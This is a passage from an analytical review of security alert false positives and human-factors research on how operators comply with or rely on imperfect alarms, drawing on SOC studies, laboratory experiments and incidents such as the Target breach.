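| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% | Matched alerts to incident reports by address and date |
| Failed attack | 3,948,645 | 27.37% | Took the alerts that an automatic blocking system had acted on, minus the benign ones |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.91% | Wrote rules and lists of approved addresses with two of the SOC's analysts |
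| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% | Could not determine the cause |

The table has no row for plain false alarms. Any that occurred are probably among the unknown alerts, along with unrecognised benign triggers, failed attacks and perhaps successful attacks that the team missed. The study therefore supports the claim that benign triggers are common, but does not show how much more common they are than plain false alarms.

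The benign share also depends on a broad definition. About 2.55 million of these benign alerts reported failures in the monitoring tool's own logging, which did not resemble an attack. Without them, benign triggers make up about 31% of all alerts. The largest remaining group, 2.7 million, came from outside companies that the SOC had hired to test its defences.

The 0.01% is even less stable. Its 1,114 alerts came from three attacks, and 1,101 of them came from the database server, mostly because the intruder used it to try more than a thousand logins on outside machines. If that intruder had been less active, the count could have been as low as 13 alerts in 14.4 million. The percentage also depends on how the monitoring tool reports scans, because it summarises a scan of many machines in one alert. When the researchers expanded these summaries to one alert per targeted machine, 14.4 million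 alerts became 49.5 million.

### One day's precision under different rules

On the day of the database attack, the SOC's monitoring tool raised 17,839 alerts. The researchers traced 1,101 to the successful attack, 4,028 to failed attacks and 7,093 to benign triggers, leaving 5,617 unexplained. The table below gives the precision for that day and for the day somebody used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency. The mining set off one of that day's 24,921 alerts. The table counts unexplained alerts as false.

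| What counts as a true alert | Database attack | Cryptocurrency mining |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks only | 6.2% | 0.004% |
| Successful and failed attacks | 28.8% | 15.8% |
| Attacks and benign triggers | 68.5% | 74.7% |

Counting alerts about failed attacks as true multiplies the first day's precision by almost five and the second day's by nearly 4,000, although the detector and its alerts are the same in every row. The unexplained alerts add more uncertainty, because if all 5,617 on the day of the database attack belonged to undiscovered successful attacks, the 6.2% would become 38%.

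A newer system has the same problem on a smaller scale. *ADR* (2026) describes an AI-based detector that watches companies' AI agents for security problems. Analysts labelled 34% of its alerts true positives, 49% false positives and 17% "true positives non-malicious", which came mainly from the company's own security testers. Its precision is therefore 34% or 51%, depending on whether the last group counts as true positives. Researchers often avoid this question by using only two labels. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), which tests language models that triage alerts, labels an alert an attack if it matches a recorded attack step and benign otherwise. This simplifies scoring, but the scores don't measure whether a model distinguishes a benign trigger from an alert with no security event behind it.

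Which alerts count as false alarms depends on the purpose of the count. An engineer who maintains a detector needs to know whether its rules match the activity they were written to detect, so benign triggers count as hits. A manager planning shifts needs to know how many alerts lead to necessary work. For research on trust, the operator's own label probably matters most. An analyst who has closed twenty alerts about the same scanner may well think of them as false alarms, even if the engineer counts them as hits.

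### Do security teams mind false positives?

Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) interviewed 18 SOC analysts and managers for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, and 15 of them said false positives were not a major issue. According to the paper's introduction, none of the interviewees considered them one, but its results table shows that one of the eight analysts (12.5%) and two of the ten managers (20%) named the problem.

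This seems to conflict with the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues and with the alert counts from Illinois. The 15 may have been thinking only of plain false alarms, not benign triggers. But Kokulu and colleagues define a false positive as legitimate activity that a system flags as malicious, which would include a scheduled scan. By that definition, their interviewees were not much troubled by benign triggers either. However, the interviewees were asked whether there are "too many" false positives, and the question as printed in the appendix doesn't define the term, so each person may have counted different things. Different definitions could therefore explain some of the disagreement, but neither study can confirm it.

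A simpler explanation may be that the questions differed. The survey asked whether false positives were frequent, while the interviewers asked whether there were too many, and a team can receive many false positives and still cope. All of the interviewees said they adjusted their tools by hand when false positives appeared, and in Illinois the automatic blocking system handled 45% of alerts without an analyst.

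The two groups of interviewees also worked in different kinds of SOC. Thirteen of the 18 people in the earlier study protected their own organisation. Five of the seven SOCs that Alahmadi and colleagues visited were outside contractors, which depend on customers to tell them what is normal. A benign trigger is easier to stop when a colleague caused it, although even then attempts to stop it can fail, as they did for the team surprised by the new security tool.

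*Ruling the Unruly* (2025), on the design of detection rules, treats the disagreement as one about which error matters more. It cites Kokulu and colleagues for the concern that detectors cover too few threats, and Alahmadi and colleagues for the concern that rules are not specific enough. The earlier interviews fit this reading. The most common complaint, from 71% of analysts and 60% of managers, was poor visibility of the network. An attack on a machine that the SOC doesn't know about may never produce an alert. One manager also said they could eliminate every false positive, but would then miss some real attacks.

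### Why misses go uncounted

That manager could count the false positives removed, but not the attacks missed as a result. A miss leaves no alert to investigate, and no team has time to check all the network activity that raised no alert. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, five practitioners agreed that their tools frequently missed security events, six disagreed and nine were neutral, perhaps because they had no way of knowing.

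Operators learn of some misses when the damage appears or an outsider reports it. Of the eleven successful attacks in the Illinois alert period, four triggered no relevant alert. Account owners discovered two of these, and other parties or tools discovered the other two. The hit rate was 7 in 11, or 64%, but only among attacks that somebody discovered. If another eleven went unnoticed, the true hit rate would be 32%, and the records would look the same. Counting failed attacks as attacks makes the problem worse, because people rarely report them.

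Even a known attack may not be clearly a hit or a miss. The intruder got into the Illinois database server at 3:42 one morning in November 2021, through an account with no password. The detector raised no alert until two minutes later, when the server began scanning 250 outside machines. It missed the break-in but caught the scanning, and might have caught nothing if the intruder had not started scanning. About a month earlier, the same attacker had scanned at least 175 of the network's machines and set off five alerts. Those scans looked like failed attacks at the time but turned out to be early signs of the break-in.

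Test attacks give a better count because the testers know how many they launched, but the result applies only to the techniques they chose, which may differ from those real intruders use. Yang and colleagues classify the 2.7 million alerts from outside testers as benign triggers. A SOC would count these alerts as false alarms when measuring its workload, but as hits when measuring its detector, because they are evidence that the detector works.

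A team can also overlook an attack that did raise an alert, as Target's did before its 2013 data breach. Some of the 3.4 million unexplained alerts in Illinois may be similar cases. A team that finds a miss can at least prevent a repeat. After an intruder mined cryptocurrency on the Illinois servers without triggering an alert, the SOC wrote new rules for that behaviour, and an alert later exposed the internal account that was mining Bitcoin.

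## False alarms and whether operators act on alerts

The alert that exposed the Bitcoin miner in Illinois was useful because somebody investigated it. Operators who have seen many false alarms may respond late or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Research on the effect is usually traced to the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz's 1984 book on the psychology of false alarms.

### Slower responses and ignored alerts

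False alarms affect operators' responses in two ways, and the milder one is delay. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, measured how quickly people responded to warnings of different precision, meaning the share of warnings that were true. According to a summary in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), most responses were quick when precision was at least 39%, but people were clearly slower at 25%, the lowest level tested. They may have been taking time to verify the warnings, an explanation that *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* draws from the same research. A delay therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people have stopped caring about the warnings.

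The second form is to ignore alerts altogether. In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. The alarms also varied in urgency, from a green light with a mild cockpit sound to a red light with an urgent one. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, a pattern called probability matching. The other 10% responded to nearly every alarm or hardly any. Bliss's 1993 dissertation, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, reports the same main figures and adds that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task had only modest effects on response rates.

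People are more likely to respond to every alarm, or to none, when they can't check whether an alarm is true. In 2003, Bliss reviewed a set of his own experiments in which 50% to 75% of alarms were true. According to Manzey and colleagues, between 0% and 12% of participants in those experiments responded in this all-or-none way when they could check, and up to 52% did when they couldn't.

### What an average response rate hides

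Manzey and colleagues tested a wider range of precision at the Technical University of Berlin. In their first experiment, 56 students played operators in a chemical plant. About every ten seconds a container passed a detector, which showed a red light if it classified the product as faulty and a green light if not. The student had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass, and meanwhile had to do subtractions to order supplies. The students could not check whether the detector was right.

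The detector had the same hit rate (80%) and false-alarm rate (40%) for everyone. The researchers varied only the share of faulty containers, from about 5% to about 82% across groups, which gave the alarms a precision of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. The students practised on 100 containers with feedback and then saw the detector's true record, so they knew how often its alarms were false.

Most students did not match their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, although the group averages looked like such probability matching. When 10% of alarms were true, for example, the students eventually responded to about 16% of them. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored at least 90% of them, 3 responded to nearly all, and 16 responded to some and ignored others. This last group mostly responded more often than matching would predict, averaging 66%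 when half the alarms were true. Of the 21 students whose alarms were true 70% or 90% of the time, 16 responded to nearly every alarm.

If a team acts on half its alerts, a SOC manager can't tell from that figure alone whether every analyst acts on half of their alerts, or half the analysts act on all of theirs and the rest act on none. In the second case, whether anyone acts on an alert about an attack depends on which analyst receives it, and sending the same analyst a second alert won't help.

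It is also unclear why some people ignore alarms and others don't. Wiczorek and Manzey note in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* that recent research has not confirmed the usual explanation, which is that false alarms reduce responses by lowering trust.

### The arithmetic of matching

Suppose 25 of every 100 alerts are true and the operator cannot tell which. The table compares three policies, and the figures for matching are averages.

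| Policy | True alerts acted on | False alerts acted on | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore every alert | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| Act on a random 25% | 6.25 | 18.75 | 62.5 |
| Act on every alert | 25 | 75 | 25 |

With q for precision and r for the share of alerts the operator acts on, the share of correct decisions is:

correct = rq + (1 − r)(1 − q)

Under matching, operators respond to a share of alerts equal to the alerts' precision (r = q). At a precision of 25%, they decide correctly on 0.0625 + 0.5625, or 62.5%, of alerts, against 75% if they ignore every alert. This gap of 12.5 percentage points is the largest that matching produces at any precision below 50%. Ignoring every alert scores higher even though it misses every attack, because the score gives an ignored attack the same weight as a wasted response.

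Now give the two errors different costs. Let C be the cost of acting on a false alert, and M the extra harm from ignoring a true one. Ignoring an alert costs qM on average, and acting on it costs (1 − q)C. Acting on every alert is therefore the better policy when:

M / C > (1 − q) / q

The right-hand side is the odds against an alert being true. At a precision of 25%, acting on an alert is justified only if a missed attack is more than three times as costly as an unnecessary response. For the detector with 18 true alerts and 1,000 false ones a day, a missed attack has to be about 56 times as costly. Few security teams would dispute that it is. The estimate of 50,000 used earlier to set the threshold would justify acting on alerts even if only one in 50,000 were true.

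The average loss from matching lies between those of the two pure policies, acting on every alert and acting on none. That loss is r(1 − q)C + (1 − r)qM, which is a straight line in r, so its lowest point is always at one of the pure policies. If the operator can't tell alerts apart, acting on a random share of them can at best equal the better pure policy.

The Berlin students gained two points for a correct decision on a container and lost two for an error of either kind. M and C were therefore equal on the alarm task alone, and ignoring all alarms was the best policy whenever fewer than half were true. Ignoring them also left more time for the arithmetic, and the students with low-precision alarms completed more orders. Manzey and colleagues call the choice to ignore alarms rational, "albeit not with respect to safety". An analyst who did the same in a SOC would be making a serious mistake,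 because a missed attack does far more harm than a false alarm. Ugarov et al. (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, observe that existing guidance on where to set a warning's threshold assumes that users weigh the two errors equally.

The derivation assumes that acting on one alert takes no time from another, which stops being true in security work once the analyst's day is full. An analyst who has time for only a quarter of the alerts, and no way to rank them, can do no better than pick at random. Her response rate would look like probability matching regardless of what she believed about the detector.

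It also treats each alert as a separate attack. If an intrusion raises ten alerts and an analyst has an independent 25% chance of acting on each, she has a 94% chance of investigating at least one. That is nearly as good as acting on all ten, with about a quarter of the work. But analysts' decisions about similar alerts are unlikely to be independent. An analyst who blames the first alert on a faulty rule will probably dismiss the other nine.

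### Checking instead of ignoring

Many operators can check the underlying evidence instead of simply acting on an alert or ignoring it. Manzey and colleagues added this option in three further experiments. Participants could open an image of the container's heat distribution, which always showed whether the product was faulty, but they couldn't work on the orders while checking it.

| Experiment | Participants | Conditions | How many people ignored the alarms |
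|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | No way to check | 16 of the 35 people with a precision of 50% or less ignored at least 90% |
| 2 | 80 | A check took about 8 seconds | Nobody with a precision of 10% or 30% ignored 90% |
| 3 | 60 | A check took about 14 seconds | 3 of 60 ignored more than 80% |
| 4 | 60 | An 8-second check, plus a third task to do at the same time | 3 of the 12 people with a precision of 10% ignored more than 90% |

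In the second experiment, the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Checking was the most common response at every precision from 10% to 70%, even though at 10% nine out of ten checks found a false alarm. People handled 98% of alarms correctly when 10% were true, but only 82% when 70% were true, because with the more precise alarms they more often skipped the check and sent good containers for rework.

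The researchers had expected people to check most at 50%, where an alarm is least informative about the container, and rarely at 10% and 90%, where acting on the more likely outcome without checking is wrong only one time in ten. The students accepted that risk at 90%, where the error would be an unnecessary rework, but not at 10%, where it would be a miss, even though both errors carried the same points penalty. The story about a chemical plant may have made misses feel more serious. Manzey and colleagues also suggest that people may find it more tolerable to err by following an automated system than by ignoring it.

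This checking took time from the other task. In the groups where half the alarms or fewer were true, students completed about 61 orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment. Nearly doubling the length of a check had little effect on how often people checked alarms. Adding a third task had a larger effect. People went back to ignoring most alarms at a precision of 10%, and at 70% they began to comply with most alarms without checking.

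An earlier study by Gérard and Manzey (2010) similarly found that people investigated alarms more often when they knew the system was unreliable. These results suggest that false alarms harm a SOC most when its team is already overloaded. Checking alerts can itself cause the overload, as it would with the 1,018 alerts a day in the earlier example.

The Berlin experiments probably overstate how much checking alerts protects a security team. The students could settle every case in seconds with the heat image, whereas an analyst may spend an hour on a login and still not know who made it. The students also worked for less than an hour, so the experiments can't show how a year of false alarms affects the habit of checking.

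Air traffic control provides evidence from experienced staff, who receive conflict alerts when two aircraft may come too close. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reports that well over half the alarms in some of these systems may be false. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined records of 495 conflict alerts from five American control centres and found that about 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no sign that the unanswered alerts were true ones or that responses were slower. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert.

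Controllers can see and follow the aircraft on radar before any alert, so they are in the best position to check whether an alert is right, which probably explains much of the result. An analyst who first learns of a login from the alert is in a weaker position to check it. The centres may also have differed in ways other than their false alerts, such as traffic or staffing, and those differences could have hidden a cry-wolf effect.

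When nobody can check an alarm, Manzey and colleagues recommend taking the decision away from the operator. If more than half of alarms are true, they would automate the response, since people comply with nearly all of them anyway. If fewer are true but a miss would be disastrous, they would require operators to respond every time, as airlines require pilots to do when the collision-avoidance system signals them to climb or descend. In security, the choice to automate should also depend on how much harm a wrong response does and how quickly someone can reverse it. If a detector locks accounts automatically and 60% of its alarms are true, four in ten lockouts will still hit a legitimate user.

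### Graded alerts

A graded alert shows the operator how likely the danger is. Researchers call a detector that gives such alerts a likelihood alarm system, an idea that Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed in 1988. The simplest version has two thresholds. Scores above the upper one produce a red alarm, and scores between the two produce a yellow warning. An ordinary alert shows the same red light whether the score is just over the threshold or far above it, so a graded alert gives the operator more information from the same detector.

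Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared the two designs in the same simulated plant. Of the ordinary detector's alarms, 43% were true, and people who couldn't check them responded to about 70%. The graded detector split the same alerts into alarms, 88% of which were true, and warnings, 29% of which were true. People responded to 99% of the alarms and 31% of the warnings. Overall they responded to fewer alerts, 47%, but those alerts were more likely to be true. The cry-wolf effect remained, but mostly for the warnings, which were more often false. Participants also reported more trust in the graded detector.

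In the same study, some participants could check the containers. Checking improved decisions with both detectors, but slowed the other task only with the ordinary detector.

In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk then tested whether more grades of alert would help. They gave each of 44 students one of three detectors, with no option to check the alerts. Each detector raised 68 alerts per 100 containers, of which 30 were faulty. The last two columns are estimated from the average response rates, assuming that people chose at random among alerts of the same colour.

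| Detector | Alerts the students acted on | Estimated true alerts ignored | Estimated unnecessary responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of alert | 38 of 68 | 13 | 22 |
| Red and yellow | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 52 yellow | 12 | 10 |
| Red, amber and yellow | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 18 amber, 1 of 34 yellow | 9 | 9 |

The students made fewer wrong decisions with two colours than with one, and fewer still with three, because they made fewer unnecessary responses. The number of misses did not differ significantly between the groups, and Wiczorek and colleagues concluded that grading could not reduce them. The evidence does not support a conclusion that strong. The estimates suggest that students left about four fewer true alerts unanswered with three colours than with one, and an experiment with only about 15 people in each group could easily have failed to detect a difference of that size.

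The bottom row of the table also suggests a simpler explanation for the benefit. The students acted on one in 34 yellow warnings, so they were treating yellow almost like green. In effect, they turned a detector with three kinds of alert into one with two kinds and a higher threshold.

Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2020), in *Do We Really Need More Stages?*, tested this explanation by adding an ordinary high-threshold detector, which raised an alarm only where the three-colour system would have shown amber or red. Of its alarms, 69% were correct. Compared with the low-threshold detector, this detector and the three-colour system made people better at separating faulty containers from good ones, but the two-colour system did not. People using the high-threshold detector also left the fewest faulty containers unrepaired, although it missed more of them than any other system.

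This works because operators can ignore more true alerts than a higher threshold removes. On the same figures, the high-threshold detector misses about six or seven of the 30 faulty containers and the low-threshold one misses about one, but operators who ignore 44% of the low-threshold alarms miss another 13. Raising the threshold reduces the combined misses of detector and operator if the operator's response rate rises by a larger factor than the detector's hits fall. Here hits fall from about 29 to 23, so the response rate has to rise by more than about a quarter.

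On the network with 20 attacks a day, analysts who matched their responses to precision would act on 1.8% of the 18 true alerts at the original threshold, or about one attack every three days. At the threshold with 18 false alarms a day, they would act on 40% of 12 true alerts, or nearly five attacks a day. No experiment has tested whether people match at a precision as low as 1.8%, and analysts who can check alerts will do better than this at both thresholds. A common reason for setting a low threshold is to avoid missing critical events. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach. Still, the Berlin results suggest that a low threshold can itself cause such misses.

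### Target and Baltimore County

In late 2013, intruders stole about 40 million payment card numbers from the US retailer Target. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in March 2014 that a malware detector from FireEye had raised alerts before any card data left the network. Monitoring staff in Bangalore passed the alerts to the security team in Minneapolis, which did not act on them. Staff of the US Senate's commerce committee also concluded in a report that Target appeared to have failed to respond to multiple automated warnings.

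The detector's alerts were hits, but the company still missed the attack. Many people cite the breach as an example of the cry-wolf effect, and it may be one, since Target said that its systems logged a vast number of events every week. But the public accounts don't show how many of the earlier alerts were false, as a share of the total, or whether the team had become slower to answer them. Target also said that its team had evaluated the activity and decided that it did not warrant immediate follow-up. If so, the analysts checked the alert and reached the wrong conclusion rather than ignoring it. The heat image in the Berlin experiments made that kind of error almost impossible.

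According to Bloomberg Businessweek, the detector could also have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that function off. With automatic deletion, no one would have had to judge the alert, but a false alarm could have led the detector to delete legitimate software.

In October 2025, an AI system that searches camera footage for guns raised an alert over a student's bag of crisps at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The school district's security staff reviewed and cancelled the alert, but the principal did not realise this and reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for support. Armed police then handcuffed and searched the student.

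The Kenwood incident is a single false alarm, so it can't establish how often the system is wrong or how staff respond after many false alarms. It does show that acting on a false alarm can do far more harm than wasting a few minutes of an analyst's time. In the rule for when to act on every alert, C has to include the danger of sending armed officers to confront a teenager. M is also very large, because a missed gun could lead to deaths, so the rule alone won't settle what the school should do. When both errors can do this much harm, a quick look at the image is very valuable. The reviewers at Kenwood checked the image and correctly judged the alert to be false, but that did not stop the response.

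At Target, two teams in turn had to pass on a true alert before anyone acted on it. Adding a second team in sequence increases misses: if each team passed on 90% of the true alerts it received, only 81% would lead to action. In Baltimore County, the alert went to both the reviewers and the school, and either could start a response. Adding a second recipient in this way increases responses to false alarms, unless a cancellation by one recipient also stops the other. If each wrongly acted on 10% of false alarms, independently of the other, 19% of false alarms would bring a response.

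## Misses and whether operators rely on silence

The reviewers and the principal at Kenwood had an alert to judge, but when a detector misses an attack, only someone already watching can catch it. How closely people watch depends on how much they rely on the detector's silence. Operators who learn that a detector misses attacks should check the underlying evidence more often, which leaves them less attention for other work.

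### Where people look when an alarm misses failures

Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, observed this shift of attention with an eye tracker. Thirty-nine student pilots flew a simulated drone, searched the ground for targets and watched gauges for system failures. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm made three false alarms and one miss over ten failures, and a fourth group's made three misses and one false alarm.

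| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time looking at the gauges, in quiet periods | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Share of time looking at the search window, in quiet periods | 50% | 59% | 56% | 46% |
| Delay before the first look at the gauges, in busy periods | 19 s after the failure | 4.5 s after the alarm | 16 s after the alarm | 4 s after the alarm |
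| Failures detected, in busy periods | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

Pilots whose alarm missed failures watched the gauges more than pilots with no alarm, and they spent less time on the search window. When the alarm sounded, they looked at the gauges as quickly as pilots with a perfect alarm. The misses therefore changed what they did while the alarm was silent, but not how they responded when it sounded.

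Despite the extra watching, pilots with the miss-prone alarm detected 58% of failures when they were busy inspecting a target, against 92% for those without an alarm. The gaze figures come from quiet periods, so the pilots may have stopped watching the gauges during inspections, when they needed to watch them. Some of the differences are also weak. For example, pilots with the miss-prone alarm found 61% of the small ground targets, against 89% for those without an alarm, but the differences between groups on that task were at best marginally significant.

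Pilots whose alarm was prone to false alarms looked at the gauges twice as much as those with the perfect alarm, although their alarm missed only one failure. Wickens and colleagues suggest that false alarms make people distrust the alarm in general, so they also keep watch when it is silent.

### Meyer's prediction

Joachim Meyer's analysis in his 2001 and 2004 papers implies that false alarms would not have this effect if people responded to warnings in the best possible way. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler state the prediction most explicitly in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*: compliance should depend on precision and not on negative predictive value, and the opposite should hold for reliance.

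The reason is that an operator never faces an alert and a silence at the same moment. The earlier rule for when to act on an alert depends on the alert's precision and the costs of the two errors. For silence, let M again be the extra harm from ignoring an attack, and let K be the cost of checking one silent case. If a check always reveals an attack, checking pays when:

(1 − negative predictive value) × M > K

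This rule does not use precision, just as the rule for alerts does not use negative predictive value. If a smoke alarm goes off for every fire but also for burnt toast, its owner still has no reason to look for fires while it is quiet.

This rule describes what people should do, and they could depart from it in either direction. Someone might treat every error as a sign that the detector is bad. False alarms would then reduce reliance, and misses would reduce compliance.

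### Thirty-two false alarms against thirty-two misses

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006; published in *Human Factors* in 2007) gave the prediction a much harder test than the drone study had. Thirty-two undergraduates at the University of Illinois used a joystick to keep a drifting target under control while monitoring a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. Each 30-second trial had a new safe range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800, and the student had to press a key if the gauge left it. At the end of each trial the screen flashed green or red to show whether the student's answer was right.

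One group worked without help, and the other three had a voice alarm. After practice, each student completed 80 trials, half of which included a failure.

| Alarm | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Precision | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 100% | 100% |
| False-alarm-prone | 40 | 0 | 32 | 8 | 56% | 100% |
| Miss-prone | 8 | 32 | 0 | 40 | 100% | 56% |

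Both imperfect alarms were right in 60% of trials. The researchers told the students whether their alarm was perfect and, if it wasn't, which kind of error to expect. By Meyer's rule, students with the false-alarm-prone alarm should have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded, and students with the miss-prone alarm should have responded to every alarm immediately.

The results below exclude one student with the miss-prone alarm, whose tracking was unusually poor. Agreement means that a student reported a failure when the alarm sounded or no failure when it was silent.

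| | No alarm | Perfect | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' sensitivity (d′) to failures | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Time to report a failure that set off the alarm | 0.91 s (no alarm) | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Agreement with hits | | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Agreement with correct rejections | | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Agreement with false alarms | | | 35% | |
| Agreement with misses | | | | 5% |

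Misses had the effect that Meyer's analysis predicts. Students with the miss-prone alarm did not rely on its silence. They caught 95% of the failures it missed, but they also reported a failure in 18% of the trials where nothing was wrong and the alarm was silent. They still answered every true alarm, and did so as fast as the students with the perfect alarm.

False alarms clearly lowered compliance. Students whose alarm was prone to false alarms took four times as long to report a true alarm as students with a perfect alarm. This was a mild form of the cry-wolf effect, since they still went along with a third of the false alarms. Their d′ was well below that of students with no alarm, so they would have monitored the gauge better without one. The miss-prone group's d′ did not differ significantly from the unaided group's.

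Dixon and colleagues also concluded that false alarms lowered reliance, contrary to the prediction. They based this on tracking error in the joystick task during the first seconds of each trial, before any failure or alarm, when students with the false-alarm-prone alarm had no reason to look at the gauge. These students' average error was 243, significantly higher than with the perfect alarm. The miss-prone group averaged 182, and the difference between the two imperfect alarms was not significant.

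The other two tracking averages seem to contradict the text. According to the text, the perfect alarm may have improved tracking, but the average error it gives is higher, and so worse, with the perfect alarm (131) than without an alarm (98). The two numbers may have been swapped, in which case the order of the groups would make sense. The false-alarm-prone group did worst either way.

Students with the false-alarm-prone alarm agreed with 92% of its silences, and students with the perfect alarm agreed with 93%, so the agreement figures do not show the same loss of reliance. This comparison could easily miss a real difference, because each student in the first group had only eight silent trials. Still, only the tracking results support the claim that false alarms reduced reliance.

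Students may also have tracked poorly because they were studying the new safe range before the alarm sounded. The false-alarm-prone alarm sounded in 72 of 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start, so a student who intended to check it had good reason to look ahead, however much she trusted the silence. Dixon and colleagues considered a similar explanation but doubted it, because students who had looked ahead should have answered faster, and these students answered more slowly. But the students may have looked ahead and then double-checked. The researchers also suggest that so many alarms were distracting in themselves, and that false alarms are more noticeable than misses, so people come to see the whole system as faulty.

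The groups had only seven or eight students each, and a failure occurred in half the trials. The students were also much better at the task than the alarms were. With the researchers' correction for perfect scores, both imperfect alarms had a d′ of about 1.4, less than half that of unaided students. An unaided analyst who faces a million log records is worse at the task than an alarm system.

### Do false alarms make people distrust silence?

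Other experiments also find that misses reduce reliance and false alarms reduce compliance, but their results differ on whether each type of error also affects the other response. Dixon and colleagues describe an earlier drone experiment (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) as partial support for the view that false alarms affect both responses, while Chen and Terrence (2008), in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, cite it as evidence that the two errors work largely separately. Participants in such studies typically encountered only two or three errors of the more common kind, so the evidence is thin and either reading is possible.

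In Stephen Rice's 2009 experiment, people searched aerial photographs for weapons. False alarms greatly reduced compliance and slightly reduced reliance, while misses greatly reduced reliance and slightly reduced compliance.

Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that the lopsided result in Illinois came from using alarms that made only one type of error. They asked 60 students to look for the digit 3 in a blurred grid of numbers, with a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat" before each image. Every cue system made both types of error. Two groups had cues with a negative predictive value of 90% and a precision of either 75% or 95%, and the other two had cues with a precision of 90% and a negative predictive value of either 75% or 95%. The researchers measured reliance by comparing each person's threshold for reporting a 3 after a green cue with their threshold when there were no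 cues.

The students relied on green cues when 95% of the red cues were correct, but showed no measurable reliance on them when only 75% of the red cues were correct, although the green cues were equally good in both groups. Changing the accuracy of the green cues had no significant effect on compliance with the red ones. The experiment was designed to look for these crossover effects, so it doesn't show how strongly misses reduce reliance.

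The experiment weakens the idea that false alarms matter more because people notice them more, since red and green cues were equally visible and the students learned after every image whether they had been right. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest instead that people are more afraid of causing a miss than a false alarm, so they stop relying on silence as soon as they have any doubt about a system. Gérard and Manzey's 2010 experiment fits this explanation. Compliance fell by about a quarter when precision dropped from 90% to 70%, but reliance fell by as much when negative predictive value dropped only from 98% to 93%.

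The effect of misses on reliance may not involve trust. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* found that trust helped explain the link between false alarms and compliance, but its analysis favoured the view that trust does not explain the link between misses and reliance. People may monitor the system more closely after misses simply because they know they have to.

False alarms probably reduce reliance when people can easily check for themselves. The result with red and green cues is better evidence for this than the tracking result, because an expected alarm can't explain it. The evidence that misses reduce compliance is weaker.

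### Which error does more harm to performance?

Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more harm than misses. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found the reverse. Their student pilots steered with a joystick while watching a display for aircraft on a collision course. For one group of 12, the alert made 10 misses and 10 false alarms in 80 encounters. For another group of 12, the alert had a lower threshold and made 4 misses and 16 false alarms. The second group steered more accurately, and their d′ for spotting conflicts was 3.38, compared with 1.89 for the first group. The second group's alert was only slightly more sensitive, and the researchers could not fully explain so large an improvement. Some of it may have come from differences between the pilots in the two groups.

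The two studies used different alarms. Even with the lower threshold, about 70% of the alerts in the collision study were true, compared with 56% for the false-alarm-prone alarm on the gauge. Checking was also harder with the gauge because each look required a small calculation. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their result to rare dangers, where far fewer than half of the alerts may be true.

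The operators' own abilities may matter too. Chen and Terrence put 24 students in a simulated tank, where they had to find enemy soldiers, operate a robot and answer questions over a radio. A system of lights and vibrations pointed to possible enemies. For half the students it made 8 false alarms and no misses, and for the other half 8 misses and no false alarms. The two versions had the same precision and negative predictive value as the two imperfect alarms in Illinois.

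Students who rated themselves good at focusing and switching attention found more enemies with the miss-prone system, as the Illinois result would suggest. Students who rated themselves poor at these skills did better with the false-alarm-prone system. The same reversal appeared in the robot task. Chen and Terrence think the second group found it hard to do several tasks at once and therefore relied on the system, which helped when it caught every enemy and hurt when it missed most of them. The two groups did not differ in how much they said they trusted the system.

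This could explain why small experiments disagree, since a few more people of one type in a group would change its average. But the reversal is based on about six students in each combination of system and ability. The pattern was different for civilians, whom the system did not point out. Students who rated their attention highly spotted more civilians with the miss-prone system, while the others did about equally well with both. The researchers call this difference significant, but their test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

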